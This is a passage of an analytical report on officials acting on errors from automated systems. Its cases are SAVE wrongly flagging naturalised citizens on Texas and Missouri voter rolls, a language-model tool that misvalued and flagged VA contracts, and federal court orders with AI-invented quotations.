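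Police departments often already have such a rule. Jacksonville Beach's policy called face search results "strictly investigative leads" well before Dillon's arrest, and according to Osorio's complaint, Florence had a similar policy. Dillon's lawyers argue that the Jacksonville Beach policy failed because it did not tell officers what evidence they needed next, how to assess the quality of a picture or what to disclose to a judge. An officer could run a search, get a witness to pick the same face, and believe he had investigated the lead.

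A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet would restrict police to algorithms that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology has evaluated. It would also require them to record every face examination, which would help a defendant learn of a search. The policy calls for a minimum accuracy in all demographic groups but leaves the percentage blank. A high minimum would reduce the number of lookalikes on a candidate list, but an officer would still have to check whether the top candidate had been near the crime.

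## Citizens flagged as noncitizens on voter rolls, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the federal government rebuilt SAVE, a system for checking immigrants' eligibility for public benefits, so that states could run their entire voter rolls through it. SAVE flagged some naturalised citizens as potential noncitizens because it relied on records from before they became citizens. Some election officials in Texas and Missouri compared the flags with other records before acting, while others suspended voters or cancelled their registrations without checking.

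### How SAVE looks up a voter

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is an online service of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and dates from 1987. Election offices rarely used it before 2025, according to Friedman and Orey (2026) in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, because each search cost money, covered one person, and required an immigration number issued by DHS, which election offices seldom have. SAVE also returned no information on citizens born in the United States.

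In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data. USCIS dropped the fees for SAVE, let states upload thousands of records at once, and connected the system to Social Security and State Department databases. States could now search by Social Security number, and by November they needed only the last four digits (USCIS, 2025). A joint investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026) is the main source on the Texas and Missouri errors. The two outlets obtained a recording in which a USCIS official, David Jennings, said of the launch, "We tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks."

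A SAVE search starts with the citizenship entry in a person's Social Security record. Immigrants often get a Social Security number well before they naturalise, and the entry may still show their old status years later. If the entry does not show that the person is a citizen, DHS looks in other databases, but it can't always find or match the person's records there. DHS's own immigration records are the most accurate, but SAVE could search them only with the person's DHS number, which it could not always locate. As a result, DHS could report a voter as a noncitizen even after naturalising them.

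The Washington Times (2026) describes two other groups at risk of being flagged. Some people were born abroad as US citizens but never obtained an official record of citizenship. Others came as children with green cards and automatically became citizens through a parent, but no one updated their files.

The American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) points out that SAVE queries other databases, so any outdated entries in them cause errors in its results. Such entries are wrong inputs, like the averaged wages behind Michigan's fraud findings.

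### One flag in Denton County, Texas

Sofia Minotti, a native of Argentina who lives north of Dallas in Denton County, became a US citizen years ago. By September 2025, Texas had uploaded its list of more than 18 million registered voters to SAVE, which flagged her as a potential noncitizen.

In late October Jane Nelson, then the Texas secretary of state, announced that SAVE had found 2,724 potential noncitizens. Her office sent each county its share of the names without first reviewing the flags. Her spokesperson, Alicia Pierce, explained that the office is not an investigative agency. Nelson's staff told counties to investigate, write to anyone whose citizenship they could not confirm, and remove people who did not respond. Voters have 30 days to answer the notice, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025), and a county can reinstate a person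 who sends proof later.

Minotti sent proof and stayed on the roll. "I really have no idea why I had to prove it," she said.

SAVE had flagged 84 voters in Denton County. Minotti and 11 others proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. Nobody had established the status of the other 58. Frank Phillips, the county's elections administrator, said he removed everyone who had not provided proof by the deadline, as the state had instructed.

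Those 58 cases were decided by the deadline, although the records had not established whether the voters were citizens. USCIS had left it to Texas to decide what to do with its results, Texas had left the investigation to the county, and the county had asked the voters. If a voter did not answer, the county could cancel the registration without anyone having examined the records behind the match. Failure to answer is weak evidence that a voter is not a citizen. A noncitizen has no proof of citizenship to send, but a citizen may also fail to answer after moving, missing the letter or being unable to find a certificate in time.

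The county's error rate was at least 14 percent (12 of 84) and would be 83 percent if all 58 were citizens. Phillips suspected that most people on the list were citizens, which would be true if at least 31 of the 58 were. He knew that the list contained mistakes but could not tell which names were wrong, and he followed the state's instructions. Nelson's office, which passed on the flags without checking them, is a better example of officials acting on errors they had not noticed.

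### Counties that checked other records

Texas could have checked the lists independently. People who register to vote while getting a driver's license must show proof of citizenship to the state's Department of Public Safety, which keeps copies. Nelson's office did not consult these records before sending out the lists and did not tell counties to do so. Several county officials said they had not thought to check them.

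Officials in Potter County, in the Texas Panhandle, did ask, and quickly confirmed that three of their nine flagged voters had proof of citizenship on file. Travis County, which includes Austin, learned in December that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had proved their citizenship to the department. Its voter registrar, Celia Israel, became even more uncomfortable about sending notices. Anderson County's clerk, Dee Wilcher, gave voters many chances to respond and did not remove them immediately.

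The table gives results for counties where it is known how the errors were discovered. For Missouri, the number of errors is the difference between the original list and a revised one.

| County | Voters flagged | Flags found to be wrong | What exposed the errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 | Proof sent by voters |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 by December 2025 | State licence records |
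| Potter, Texas | 9 | 3 | State licence records |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 | Revised federal results |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | Revised federal results |

The figure for Travis County is disputed. According to The Washington Times, the county later told DHS that the Department of Public Safety had already verified 65 of the 97. The county may have counted everyone who registered through the department, which requires proof, not just those whose documents it had seen, but neither account explains the difference.

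ProPublica and the Tribune found at least 87 voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens in 29 Texas counties. They collected data from 97 counties that had checked licence records or sent notices, where just over 5 percent of the flagged voters had proved to be citizens. This is a minimum, because it leaves out citizens who had not replied and whose documents nobody had looked up. Later research put the share in Texas at more than one in five.

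Texas had made a similar mistake in 2019, when it announced that it had identified 95,000 registered voters as potential noncitizens. Many turned out to be naturalised citizens with outdated records (The Texas Tribune, 2025), so officials had good reason to expect this kind of error.

Nelson's office eventually asked the Department of Public Safety to check all 2,724 names. In April 2026 Nelson wrote to USCIS that counties had obtained citizenship documents from some of the people flagged, and asked the agency to tell her office if it could confirm that any others were citizens. She also warned that state licence records sometimes show the wrong citizenship status. The department's independent check could therefore be wrong too, though a copy of a passport is strong evidence of citizenship whatever the status field says. By July, when The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on the letter, USCIS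 had not replied and the state had not yet sent counties the results of its check.

### Missouri suspended voters first

Missouri first searched for about 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to doubt, rather than its whole roll. In early November 2025, a USCIS official wrote to Missouri and four other states that some of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens, and attached corrected results.

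Missouri then sent counties lists based on the corrected data. The secretary of state's office said it would verify the flags, but told local officials to block the listed voters from voting in the meantime. SAVE had initially flagged more than 1,200 people in seven of the state's ten most populous counties alone.

Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, looked up the registration forms of the people on her list. The second person had registered at his naturalisation ceremony with help from one of her staff, whose initials were on the form. Clerks elsewhere recognised neighbours and colleagues on their lists. The St. Louis city election board changed nobody's status, on its lawyer's advice. In December, about 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the Missouri House that there were better ways than SAVE to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

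Later that month, the state's election integrity director, Nick La Strada, asked USCIS why a voter whom SAVE had flagged as a noncitizen in October now appeared as a citizen. The agency replied that it had since gained access to passport data. In January 2026 the state sent counties shorter lists and told them to restore the voters flagged by mistake. St. Louis County's list fell from 691 names to 133.

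State officials had less excuse than the clerks. They had already been told in the November correction that the system's results were unreliable, yet they ordered the suspensions before checking the results themselves. When reporters asked whether that was a problem, Secretary of State Denny Hoskins said it was a "good point".

### The arithmetic of searching for something rare

Noncitizens are rare on voter rolls, just as wanted cars are rare among the cars a plate reader scans, so here too an accurate search can produce mostly false flags. Suppose a state has ten million registered voters, 1,000 of them noncitizens, and a search catches every noncitizen but wrongly flags 0.02 percent of citizens. The search would wrongly flag about 2,000 citizens (9,999,000 × 0.0002), or two-thirds of the roughly 3,000 people flagged.

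In general, let *p* be the share of voters who are noncitizens, *d* the share of noncitizens that the search catches, and *f* the share of citizens that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are wrong is then

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

In the example, the error rate *f* is 0.02 percent, which is twice the share of noncitizens on the roll, *p*, at 0.01 percent. For wrong flags to make up only a tenth of all flags, the search could flag no more than about 111 citizens by mistake, or roughly one in 90,000.

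The number of citizens who lose their registrations depends on what officials do next. The table continues the invented example. Officials first check licence records, which clears half of the wrongly flagged citizens. They then send a notice to the rest, and 30 percent of them do not answer in time.

| Stage | Citizens | Noncitizens | Citizens' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the voter roll | 9,999,000 | 1,000 | 99.99% |
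| Flagged by the search | 2,000 | 1,000 | 67% |
| Still flagged after the licence check | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Cancelled after the deadline | 300 | 1,000 | 23% |

Without the licence check, 600 citizens would lose their registrations instead of 300.

Texas's 2,724 flags amounted to 0.015 percent of its registered voters. Even if every flag had been wrong, SAVE would have mislabelled only about one voter in 6,600, so its accuracy across the whole roll is very little help in judging whether a particular flag is correct.

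Checking a smaller group of voters whose citizenship is in doubt, as Missouri did, normally makes flags more reliable, because noncitizens make up a larger share of the group. The flags in St. Louis County were still too unreliable. Missouri's group of 6,000 probably included unusually many naturalised citizens, whose records SAVE was most likely to get wrong.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE's accuracy on voter rolls in December 2026. The study found that SAVE flagged 0.018 percent of voters as possible noncitizens and that 22 percent of those flagged were citizens. It called the true error rate "likely higher", according to *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026). If both rates applied to the same million voters, SAVE would flag about 180 of them, including about 40 citizens. The one-in-five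 figure is a share of flagged voters, but *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) describes it as a share of all voters, saying that the system misidentified "at least one in five American voters".

### The officials' defence

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs SAVE, acknowledged that SAVE can't always find the latest information on people born abroad. He said that when it cannot verify a voter's citizenship, the state decides what to do. USCIS said in a statement quoted by Michigan Public that the programme "is doing exactly what it is supposed to do". Hoskins said that no system is completely accurate, and his spokesperson called SAVE valuable but said its results needed "careful, layered review before any action is taken".

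On this view, a flag only starts an inquiry, which is also how police defend face searches. The Bipartisan Policy Center's study partly supports this view. It found that SAVE performs poorly as the sole test of citizenship but is useful as a first screen, since it can confirm that most voters are citizens and leave officials a short list to investigate. SAVE also flagged people who were ineligible, including the 14 in Denton County whom election workers had registered by mistake. Friedman and Orey report that a Utah audit using SAVE identified 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens among more than two million voter records.

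The defence correctly describes how to use SAVE, but not what Missouri did when it suspended voters before the inquiry, or what happened to Denton County voters who missed the deadline. Broderick said that DHS also refers flagged voters for possible criminal investigation, since falsely claiming citizenship when registering is a crime. By March 2026 the department had flagged more than 25,000 names and referred more than 20,000 to its investigators, The Washington Times reported.

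USCIS also told Congress that SAVE was 98 percent accurate in 2025, down from 99 percent the year before. This does not contradict the 22 percent error rate among flagged voters, because the 98 percent measures how often USCIS employees got the right answer when they checked a case by hand, and SAVE still handles benefit applications as well as voter rolls. Election officials need to know how many of the flagged voters are citizens, which the 98 percent does not measure. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who wants a system for finding noncitizen voters, called 98 percent "pretty good" for a government programme.

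### Notices, cancellations and lost votes

Far more citizens were wrongly flagged than are known to have lost a chance to vote. Some counties never sent notices, and some that did send them did not remove voters who failed to reply. No statewide count of Texas cancellations has appeared, so it is unknown how many citizens lost their registrations, though some did. A federal appeals court considering SAVE in September 2026 noted that Texas voters had lost their registrations after being wrongly flagged, according to *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*, an article from Democracy Docket, a news site that opposes the programme.

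A citizen whose registration is cancelled can get back on the roll by sending proof of citizenship if they notice in time, but one who finds out at the polling place may be unable to cast a regular ballot. ProPublica and the Tribune did not report any such case. The Texas lists came out during early voting in the state and local elections of 2025, and a member of Nelson's staff told one county official that she had orders not to discuss them until it was over. That probably kept the flags from affecting those elections.

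Unlike a notice, Missouri's instruction made flagged voters ineligible immediately, before they could respond. In the counties that followed it, people whom SAVE had flagged by mistake remained ineligible until the January correction. It is unclear whether any of them tried to vote during those weeks.

### Court rulings and the November 2026 elections

The League of Women Voters and others sued DHS over the expansion. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2025), federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan at first refused to suspend it. In June 2026 she blocked it, ruling that it violated Americans' privacy rights and could lead officials to remove eligible voters. DHS switched off some of the new features. In July another federal judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana, which had an earlier settlement with the department. Neither ruling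 stopped states from pursuing flags they already had, and Texas continued its investigations.

The appeals court declined to pause Sooknanan's ruling, citing the risk from outdated records and DHS's warning that inaccurate Social Security data could produce "incomplete or false results". On 25 September the Supreme Court voted six to three to put the ruling on hold while the case continued, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). States could use the expanded system again. By then they had run at least 67 million registrations through it.

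The decision came 39 days before the midterm elections. Its immediate effect was probably small because federal law bars most states from systematically removing voters in the last 90 days before an election, as Hays Post's *Read the ruling* (2026) explained. At the end of September, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that the administration's efforts had not produced purges large enough to meaningfully affect the midterms. Even a small purge can keep some citizens from voting, and the 90-day limit does not help anyone who had not noticed that a county cancelled their registration earlier.

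In July 2026 DHS said it had found 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of California, Nevada, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ten times as many as SAVE had helped flag across all participating states by March. DHS did not disclose its method, and election officials in those states doubted the figure, according to OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026). Officials cannot check the figure without a list of names and the records behind it.

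Trump and his allies intend to pursue more voter fraud cases in 2027, according to *Trump and his allies lost on Election Day* (Nissenbaum, 2026). The Bipartisan Policy Center has proposed that Congress instead adapt a system the Social Security Administration built in 2004 to verify people who register with a Social Security number. The centre thinks this system could be more accurate than SAVE and less exposed to political change. The system does not currently check citizenship, and if it relied on Social Security's existing citizenship entries, it would have the same trouble with people who had naturalised since getting their number.

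In Texas, voting-rights groups and some voters sued in March 2026, arguing that the state should have checked its own licence records before sending the flags to counties. The case was still pending in July.

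## Language-model errors in federal offices and courts, 2025 to 2026

A language model can produce a quotation, a name or a sum of money that was never in any record, whereas the wrong voter flags in Texas and Missouri mostly came from records that had once been true. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders containing invented material after litigants pointed it out. That spring, a language model at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. It also flagged more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation, but nobody has traced a cancellation to one of its errors.

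### How a language model invents content

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the program adds one of the more probable ones. Training adjusts these probabilities to fit patterns in a huge amount of text, but nothing in the procedure requires a figure or quotation to come from a real document. Suppose an official supplies a contract and asks for its total value. If the value appears once and is clearly labelled, the most probable answer is usually the right one. If the value is missing, or the page contains five different sums, the most probable answer may still be some dollar figure, because a dollar figure normally follows such a request. Similarly, a request for legal authority can produce a quotation in a judge's style that no judge ever wrote.

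Language models produce invented text by the same process as accurate text, and the two look the same on the page. But invented text is often easy to expose, because anyone with the contract or court decision can look for the figure or quotation in it. A Washington teacher who doubted a value-added score would have needed the whole city's test data to check it.

### The VA's contract tool

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs about 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and it buys many services from private companies. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined the department on 17 March. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then led by Elon Musk.

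In *DOGE Days*, Lavingia describes the existing review as slow manual work that involved finding each contract, contacting the person responsible and deciding whether the service was necessary. He counted more than 90,000 active contracts, while the department gives a total of 76,000. He proposed using a language model to flag candidates for cancellation. ProPublica (2025), which obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source, reported that he finished a first version of the code on his second day, using AI to help write it.

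The program sent each contract to the model twice. The first request asked for basic facts, such as the supplier, a description of the service and the total value, and told the model to write "Not found" for anything it could not find. The second asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel.

Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, a few pages that contained little more than summary information. ProPublica reported that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

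*DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, Orlando Advocate's reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes long extracts from the instructions. Under them, the model was to spare contracts for direct patient care, such as bedside nurses, and for consultants whose work the department could not do itself. It was to flag diversity programmes, services "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and any work that employees could easily take over. The instructions included long lists of examples for both categories. For open-ended contracts, under which the department orders services as it needs them, the model was to "be more aggressive about termination" unless they covered core medical services or benefits.

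One part of the instructions listed clarifications "based on past analysis errors", all of which told the model to flag more contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably found an earlier version not aggressive enough. Nobody seems to have added a clarification after finding a contract the model had wrongly flagged.

Lavingia put the flagged contracts at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees. He told ProPublica that the department cancelled nothing "without human review", and added, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

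### Wrong values and doubtful flags

Some contracts that the model valued at $34 million were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that in some cases the model had been given an outdated version of the contract, and in others it had taken an unrelated number from the page. Neither cause obviously explains why the $34 million figure came up about 1,100 times. Perhaps many contracts shared a standard page containing that number.

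An official could have spotted this error without opening any contracts. Eleven hundred contracts at $34 million each would cost $37.4 billion, and sorting the list by value would have put the identical figures together. The repetition was a reason to check, as were the identical weekly wages in Michigan's fraud cases. The correct values were in USASpending, a public database of federal contracts, so the program did not need to get them from a language model.

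The wrong values may not have affected which contracts the model flagged, because the second request used the contract text again, not the facts extracted by the first. The published extracts also set no cost threshold and mention price only for maintenance contracts. A false value of $34 million could still have influenced an official looking for large savings.

The flags are harder to judge because some of the tool's instructions conflicted and others were crude. A flag counts as a system error here if it broke those instructions. The table applies this test to four contracts that ProPublica described.

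| Flagged contract | Relevant instruction | Did the flag break the instructions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance of ceiling lifts used to move patients | Spare maintenance of critical medical equipment | Probably |
| Compliance work on medical records and billing | Spare billing and coding compliance audits | Probably |
| Internet service for VA offices | Spare IT infrastructure that directly supports patient care, but flag basic IT support | Unclear |
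| A core part of the VA's purchasing system | Flag services several layers removed from care | Probably not |

The ceiling-lift contract is the clearest example of a conclusion without a basis. The model returned "Not found" for every fact it was supposed to extract, yet still recommended cancellation, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract described the lifts as "critical safety devices". Even in this case, the instructions were not entirely consistent, because they also listed "healthcare technology management" as a service to flag, and hospitals use that term for work that includes maintaining medical equipment.

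A reviewer who read the model's explanation for the ceiling lifts could have seen that it rested on an assumption. The explanation for the internet contract contained no such warning. It described the service correctly and based the recommendation on the grounds that connectivity was far removed from clinical care and that employees could probably provide it. To reject the recommendation, an official had to know that the hospitals needed the connection and that the department had nobody to replace the supplier.

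### How much time reviewers had

VA employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours to justify keeping a contract. An internal email limited the justification to 255 characters, about two sentences. Both accounts date from before Lavingia arrived, so they describe the department's review process but not the review of his list.

The department's inspector general later documented that on 21 February 2025, officials received 1,049 contract actions to review, get approved and report on in less than 11 hours, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). That is one every 38 seconds across the department, though many offices shared the work. Some offices did not finish, and a director told the inspector general that senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. The department had a questionnaire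 that asked, among other things, whether a contract provided care directly to veterans, but the deadlines left too little time to use it properly.

It is unclear how long staff had for the 2,000 flagged contracts, which arrived more than three weeks later. Reading them at half an hour each would have taken about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months for one full-time employee. Senior officials kept sending orders to justify, pause, terminate or reinstate contracts until June.

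Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the wrong contract values. If so, reviewers caught at least some of the model's mistakes, just as Allegheny County's hotline staff made up for many of their tool's wrong scores. But his statement was about the values, not the flags, and it is not known how many flags staff rejected.

### Cancelled contracts on the list

ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts by June 2025. One covered maintenance of a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. Another paid Columbia University to analyse blood samples for a research project, and others were for recruiting nurses and for measuring and improving nursing care. The ceiling-lift contract is not among the cancelled ones that ProPublica named.

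None of these cancellations is known to have resulted from a wrong output. The published extracts exempt critical medical equipment but do not mention research equipment, so the flag on the sequencing contract may have been consistent with them. Even if a flag was wrong, the VA could have cancelled the contract for its own reasons.

The timing also makes the tool's influence uncertain. On 24 and 25 February, Secretary Doug Collins announced plans to cancel hundreds of contracts, according to the Senate Veterans’ Affairs Committee (2025) letter in which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked for an investigation. Someone leaked a list of more than 870 contracts. On 3 March, after officials had paused some of the cancellations, the department reduced the number to 585. Lavingia wrote his program two weeks later.

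The tool therefore cannot have selected those 585 contracts. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) refers to about 600 cancelled contracts and describes AI's role in choosing what to cut as "prominent", which is hard to reconcile with the dates. Blumenthal's claim that the tool resulted in "wholesale slashing", reported in Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025), is hard to reconcile with them too. The department kept cancelling contracts after March, and the tool may have influenced some of those decisions.

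Some overlap between the two lists would occur by chance, so two dozen matches on their own are weak evidence that the tool led to cancellations. ProPublica reported that Democratic staff on the Senate committee had counted 655 cancelled contracts. A random draw of 2,000 of the VA's 76,000 contracts would include about 17 of those 655 (2,000 ÷ 76,000 × 655). ProPublica's two dozen is a minimum, so the true overlap could be much larger.

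Blumenthal and King asked the inspector general to identify the terminated contracts that Lavingia's work had flagged. Tracing a cancellation to an error would also require the date of the decision and the reviewer's reasons. The inspector general examined 2,210 contract actions and reported in September 2026 that the department had terminated 435, worth about $1.1 billion, according to *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026). The department had reinstated the rest or never terminated them for convenience, which means ending a contract because the government considers that to be in its interest.

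### The department's reply

Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, called the contract review a "commonsense precedent". He said decisions followed "careful and methodical multilevel reviews by VA employees", including the specialists responsible for each contract, and that the terminations would not harm veterans' care. He added that the department would not cancel a service for veterans without a plan to replace it.

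The reversals in late February and early March support part of this reply because they show that officials could stop a cancellation. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the inspector general also found that the rushed reviews generally complied with the rules for terminating contracts. But complying with those rules does not show that anyone had determined whether a hospital needed the service. "Careful and methodical" is a poor description of what happened on 21 February, however staff handled Lavingia's list when they received it a few weeks later.

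ProPublica's reporters could examine the tool only because a source gave them the code. Suppliers who lost contracts could not have known from a termination notice that a language model had flagged them. Lavingia had published a version of the program online in late March, with Musk's approval, and some contractors asked him how it worked. DOGE dismissed him in May after he spoke to a magazine. The VA declined to say whether it would keep using the tool.

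### A $21 billion figure sent to Congress

VA officials did pass on a serious error from another piece of software. In May 2025 the department told Congress that a single contract action was worth more than $21 billion, about 284 times the inspector general's figure of just over $74 million. Bureaucracy Times attributes the inflated figures to a dashboard that miscalculated contract values and to officials who did not understand contracting terms.

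This case comes closer than the flagged contracts to an official acting on a system error without noticing it. The dashboard's figure was identifiably wrong, and the officials who compiled the list could have rejected it. But they were deciding what to tell Congress, not whether to end a contract. Nothing links the dashboard's error to Lavingia's language model.

The mistakes made the savings look far larger than they were. The VA initially reported terminating $120.9 billion in contracts, according to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026). One contract's $21 billion figure should have been easy to question, since the contract's actual value was on record. In April 2026 the VA sent Congress a corrected list, which the inspector general did not audit.

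### Two orders with invented material

Invented material reached official decisions in the federal courts. Judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew orders they had issued in unrelated cases in summer 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether they or their staff had used AI, and released their replies on 23 October.

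Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on a securities lawsuit. Bloomberg Law (2025) reported that the resulting order contained quotations from court cases that did not exist. In a passage quoted by FedScoop, Neals wrote that the intern had acted "without authorization, without disclosure" and had broken the rules of both Neals's chambers and the law school. He wrote that the draft "was released in error — human error", and that he withdrew it as soon as someone alerted his chambers to the problem.

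In Wingate's chambers, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI service that answers questions from sources it finds, to bring together information from the court's file on the case. Wingate said the clerk used it "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025). The opinion that appeared on 20 July referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case. Wingate wrote that it was an early draft that "should have never been docketed", meaning entered in the court's public record.

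Reuters (2025) reported that neither order went through the chambers' usual review before release. In Wingate's chambers, that review normally involved several lawyers. Both judges signed the final rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025), but their signatures do not establish how closely they had read the text. They may have read it and missed the invented material, or they may have assumed that staff had checked it, much as Sergeant Kim assumed that a colleague had read Denise Green's licence plate.

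Both orders count as cases here, though Neals's does so less clearly. His court had not adopted ChatGPT, and the intern had no permission to use it. But its output entered an official order, which Neals had full authority to reject and issued without noticing the errors. This is hard to call automation bias on his part, because the intern had not disclosed using ChatGPT. Neals may have trusted the research as a person's work, without knowing that it came from ChatGPT.

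Both chambers had the evidence needed to catch the errors. A lawyer who knew Wingate's case could have recognised that some of the people named in the opinion were not involved. The false quotations in Neals's order were harder to notice because they seemed plausible. To catch them, someone had to open each cited decision and search for the words.

ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reported that the litigants found the errors. Litigants are unusually well placed to catch errors in court orders because each side receives the full text and usually has a lawyer, and the losing side has reason to look for mistakes. At Lamonte Mims's bail hearing, the prosecutor also had a reason to look for an error but vouched for the score. That error may have been harder to spot, because the prosecutor would have had to find a jail sentence in a criminal record and compare it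 with the form, while a false quotation appears in the order itself.

### New rules in the two chambers

Wingate began requiring a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, according to his letter as quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders* (2025). A clerk who reads only for sound reasoning and clear prose could still approve a draft full of invented quotations. If one of 30 quotations is false, a clerk who looks up five at random has a 17 percent chance of finding it (5 ÷ 30), so the clerk has to look up all 30 to be sure of catching it.

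A draft could also bypass Wingate's new review, as the July draft bypassed the old one. Requiring a second clerk to approve each draft makes the process stricter, but the chambers also needs a way to stop an unapproved draft from being filed.

Neals banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported that the ban dismayed some supporters of AI, and that other judges and law professors saw more to gain from embracing it. A clearer ban may deter people who were unsure of the rules, but it may not be enough, because by Neals's own account the intern had already violated chambers policy. Neals also told Grassley that he had taken steps to improve the review of rulings.

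These changes apply only to the two judges' own chambers. Grassley wanted the federal judiciary to regulate AI use formally, and he released a reply from Robert Conrad, director of the office that administers the federal courts. In a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley argued that it did not matter which staff member had used AI, because a lawyer could not excuse a faulty brief by blaming a paralegal. He is right about who is responsible for an order, but how the errors arose matters for preventing more of them. A rule requiring staff to disclose AI use would not have caught the New Jersey quotations if the intern had ignored that rule too. A clerk who looked up every quotation would have found the errors without knowing that anyone had used ChatGPT.

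## What the cases share, where they differ, and what oversight rules ask for

The table lists cases in which an official had the authority to reject a wrong output but acted on it, apparently without noticing the error. The last column shows how long it took for someone to discover or correct the error, counted from the decision or, for a lasting fault, from when the fault began.

| Case | Kind of error | What the official saw | Check that would have exposed it | Who found it | How long it took |
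| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco plate stop, 2009 | False match: one misread character | Heard a full plate number by radio | Reading the whole plate | The sergeant, after the search | 20 minutes or less |
| Maryland sentencing worksheets | Human arithmetic mistakes | A recommended sentence | Redoing the worksheet | Researchers | Study published in 2012 |
| Washington teacher ratings, 2013 | Fault in code | A score without its calculation | A second program run on the same data | The contractor | Months |
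| Michigan fraud findings, 2013–15 | Faulty rules and averaged wages | Averaged wages, unanswered questionnaires | Weekly payroll, contact with the claimant | Claimants and appeal judges, later staff | 7 months to an early ruling, 22 to the switch-off |
| New York parole score, 2016 | Wrong input | A high risk score | Depends on which input was wrong | The prisoner | By his 2017 hearing |
| Allegheny hotline scores, 2016–19 | Wrong input: false zeros | A score, with family records available | Comparing the model's inputs with the records | Unclear | 30 months until corrected |
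| San Francisco bail score, 2017 | Wrong input: a missing jail sentence | The form and the criminal record | Comparing the two | Officials, after a killing | Weeks |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | False match | A face match and a line-up pick | Comparing the picture with him in person | Williams and the detectives | A day after his arrest |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | False match | A face match and a line-up pick | Seeing her in person | The investigating officer | Hours after her arrest |
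| Angela Lipps, Fargo, 2025 | False match | A face match and a resemblance | Her bank records | Her lawyer | More than five months |
| Texas voter flags, 2025 | Wrong input: old citizenship records | A list of names | State licence records | Voters and county staff | Weeks to months |
| Missouri voter flags, 2025 | Wrong input: old citizenship records | A list of names, after a warning | Registration forms, newer federal data | County clerks and the federal agency | About two months |
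| Two federal court orders, 2025 | Invented content | A draft order | Looking up each quotation and name | Litigants | By October 2025 |

The Maryland and Allegheny rows fit less well than the others, because Maryland's judges may have noticed some of the mistakes and Allegheny's staff compensated for many of the wrong scores. The table leaves out Arkansas, where the assessor had no authority, and the contract list at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), because nobody has traced a cancellation to one of its errors. It also leaves out Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida, because he alleges that the detective knew of evidence in his favour.

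Officials may have missed these errors because they lacked independent evidence, relied on a second check that depended on the first, left the checking to one another, or had too little time or reason to check.

### Whether independent evidence existed

The Washington ratings are the only case that a lack of independent evidence clearly explains, because school officials had no practical way to recalculate a score. The same lack explains part of Michigan's record, because many investigators had only the averaged wages that the software had used.

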